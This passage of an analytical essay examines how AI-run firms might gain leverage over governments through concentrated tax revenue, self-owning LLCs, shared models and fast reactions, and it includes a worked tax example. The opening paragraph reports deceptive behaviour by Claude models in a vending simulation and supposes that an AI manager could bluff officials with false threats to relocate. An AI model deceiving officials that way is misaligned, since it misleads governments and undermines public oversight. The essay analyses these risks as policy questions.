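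AI-run firms might also mislead officials. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that several Claude models had behaved deceptively in the simulation, that Opus 4.8 behaved better, and that the later Claude Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier models' behaviour. An AI manager that behaved deceptively could threaten to move a firm out of a country without planning to do so. Human managers also make such threats, and officials cannot easily check whether either kind of manager means them.

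### When a state no longer depends on wages

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes an argument about citizens that is much like Block's. Governments have needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given even undemocratic governments a reason to educate them and meet some of their demands. If AI does most of the work, governments will need people less. Elections may continue, but one of the pressures that made governments responsive will have weakened. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because companies and governments have their own reasons to replace people with cheaper AI.

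Their closest real example is the rentier state, a country that gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Its government depends less on taxing its citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

AI could have a similar effect. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. Wages start at 60 per cent of output, roughly the long-run American share that Kulveit and colleagues cite. AI then raises output by a fifth but takes over much of the work, and five AI firms earn £600 billion of the country's profits.

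| £ billion a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Wages | 600 | 240 |
| Profits | 400 | 960 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 72 |
| Tax on profits | 80 | 192 |
| Of which from the five largest firms | 8 | 120 |
| Total tax revenue | 260 | 264 |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of wages leaves | 18 | 7.2 |
| Revenue lost if one of the five largest firms leaves | 1.6 | 24 |

The treasury collects about as much as before, but from different taxpayers. Before the change, it would have lost far more revenue if workers earning a tenth of the country's wages had left than if a large firm had. Afterwards, losing a single AI firm would reduce revenue as much as losing workers who earn a third of the country's wages.

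The government would probably also have more people to support. If it spent £150 billion a year on people who had lost their wages and one firm left, it would lose revenue equal to 16 per cent of that budget. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The example suggests that the government would in turn depend on a handful of firms.

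The threat to a government would depend on what a firm could take with it. An AI firm with few employees would eliminate few jobs by leaving, so step 4 would work mainly through lost revenue and benefit cuts. The firm could also move its reported profits and leave its data centres where they were. A global minimum tax would reduce the gain from doing so. Each AI firm in the example earns £120 billion and pays £24 billion in tax. If it had to pay 15 per cent anywhere else, moving would save it £6 billion instead of £24 billion. The exemption for American multinationals weakens this protection where it would matter most.

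Many countries would lose tax on wages and gain little tax on profits, because the AI firms would earn their profits elsewhere. These countries could tax the firms' local sales, but they might then face the kind of American pressure that made Canada withdraw its digital services tax.

Norway complicates the comparison with rentier states. It takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits and has remained a democracy, helped by institutions that predate the oil. It can tax profits this heavily partly because an oilfield cannot move. A state that lived on AI profits might be as independent of its citizens as a rentier state, but without the same control over the source of its revenue.

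The example is hypothetical, and nobody knows whether wages will fall that far. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American labour share as stable for over a century. A narrower measure, which leaves out the self-employed, put employee pay at 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times reported that the year could be the first below half since records began in 1929, but the figure does not show how much of the decline AI caused. Voters could also still remove a government that neglected them, however much revenue it had, so the argument is most worrying where elections are already weak.

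### Whether a company can exist without people

Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may one day effectively own themselves. Existing company law makes this difficult, although lawyers disagree about how difficult. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires corporate directors to be human. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. A limited liability company (LLC), the usual form for small American businesses, is more flexible because it does not need a board.

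In 2014, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a way to use that flexibility. A person would set up an LLC, write an operating agreement that commits it to follow a computer program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. The program would then control a company that could still own property, sign contracts and go to court. Matthew Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, rejected this reading of the law. Many American states dissolve an LLC that stays without members for a set period, often 90 days. Two LLCs that owned each other would each have a member, though not a human one, and a court might well refuse to accept the arrangement.

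In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki argued that governments would struggle to ban such companies. States compete for company registrations, companies can easily move their registration, and officials often do not know who controls the companies they register. As with tax competition, one permissive jurisdiction can weaken everyone else's rules. Some states have passed laws about AI's legal status. Utah's, passed in 2024, forbids its public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person, but it does not clearly prevent a human-owned company from following a program's decisions.

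Existing AI-run businesses are not trying to do without people. Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, because the company does not want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgment alone. For Lindblom's argument, however, who makes the decisions matters more than who legally owns the business. If human owners routinely approve the software's recommendations, investment will respond to policy much as it would if they had no legal control.

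### Faster reactions and shared models

No AI-run firm is yet large enough to influence a government, so predictions about the leverage such firms would have are inferred from smaller systems and human investors. They may have more leverage than firms run by people, partly because they could react faster. A board may take months to reconsider a factory, while software could revise every planned project on the day a minister publishes a bill. Before parliament voted, officials would then learn how much investment they could lose, and they could still easily back down. Moving a finished factory would still take as long as it does now.

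Many firms may also rely on the same few models. Suppose 100 firms each decide whether to cancel a project after a tax rise, and each is 60 per cent likely to cancel. If they judge independently, close to 60 will cancel. If they all follow one model that gives every firm the same answer, there is a 60 per cent chance that all 100 cancel and a 40 per cent chance that none do. The average number of cancellations is the same, but a minister planning for the worst case now has to allow for losing every project. Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey raised a similar concern about financial markets in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020).

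Firms would give the model different instructions and data, so its answers to them would not match perfectly. If the model were on sale to everyone, the treasury could also buy it. Officials could describe a draft tax to it and see whether it recommended cancelling projects. This might keep them from abandoning some policies needlessly, or it might lead them to drop policies before anyone else had heard of them.

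Governments could also lose the chance to bargain. Henry Paulson got nine bankers to accept public money by calling them to a meeting, and public anger sometimes pressures a company into reversing a decision. Neither approach works on a fund that follows a fixed rule. But a government can satisfy such a rule without persuading anybody, as Indonesia has been trying to do, and an AI agent that handles its own correspondence can negotiate. It may even be easy to persuade, since reporters at The Wall Street Journal talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

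### Human owners and government rules

Owners and directors can overrule or replace the software, and governments can hold them responsible if they do not. If a program chose a factory site, a minister could still call the chair of the board. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken this control, because firms that supervise their AI closely may fall behind firms that let it decide. That seems plausible for pricing, which involves thousands of small decisions. It is less obvious for a data centre that costs billions, since a few weeks of human review would add little to the construction time.

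Governments can also change the rules that automated investors follow. In the 2010 crash, prices began to recover after a futures exchange's system paused trading for five seconds, and American regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. In 2020 the Trump administration pressed the pension plan for federal employees to halt its switch to an index that included Chinese shares, and in 2023 the plan's board chose a version of the index that excluded them. Writing a rule for software is easier than changing the habits of thousands of investors. But rules that cover only domestic funds don't bind foreign ones, and few governments control as much pension money as the American government does.

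A government also has some leverage over a data centre between processor upgrades, but a firm that expects higher taxes or stricter rules in that period might build elsewhere.

Public ownership would change step 1 itself. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Suppose the government in the earlier example owned a fifth of one AI firm and the firm paid out all its after-tax profit. At first the government would collect £24 billion in tax and £19.2 billion in dividends. If the firm moved to a country that charged 15 per cent, the government would lose the tax, but its dividends would rise to £20.4 billion. Shareholders are paid wherever the firm reports its profits, and the lower tax rate would leave more profit to pay out.

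Few governments could afford such a stake, and those that bought one would have a new reason to protect the firm's profits. Officials who once feared that a safety rule would drive an AI company abroad might now oppose the rule because it would reduce the government's dividends.
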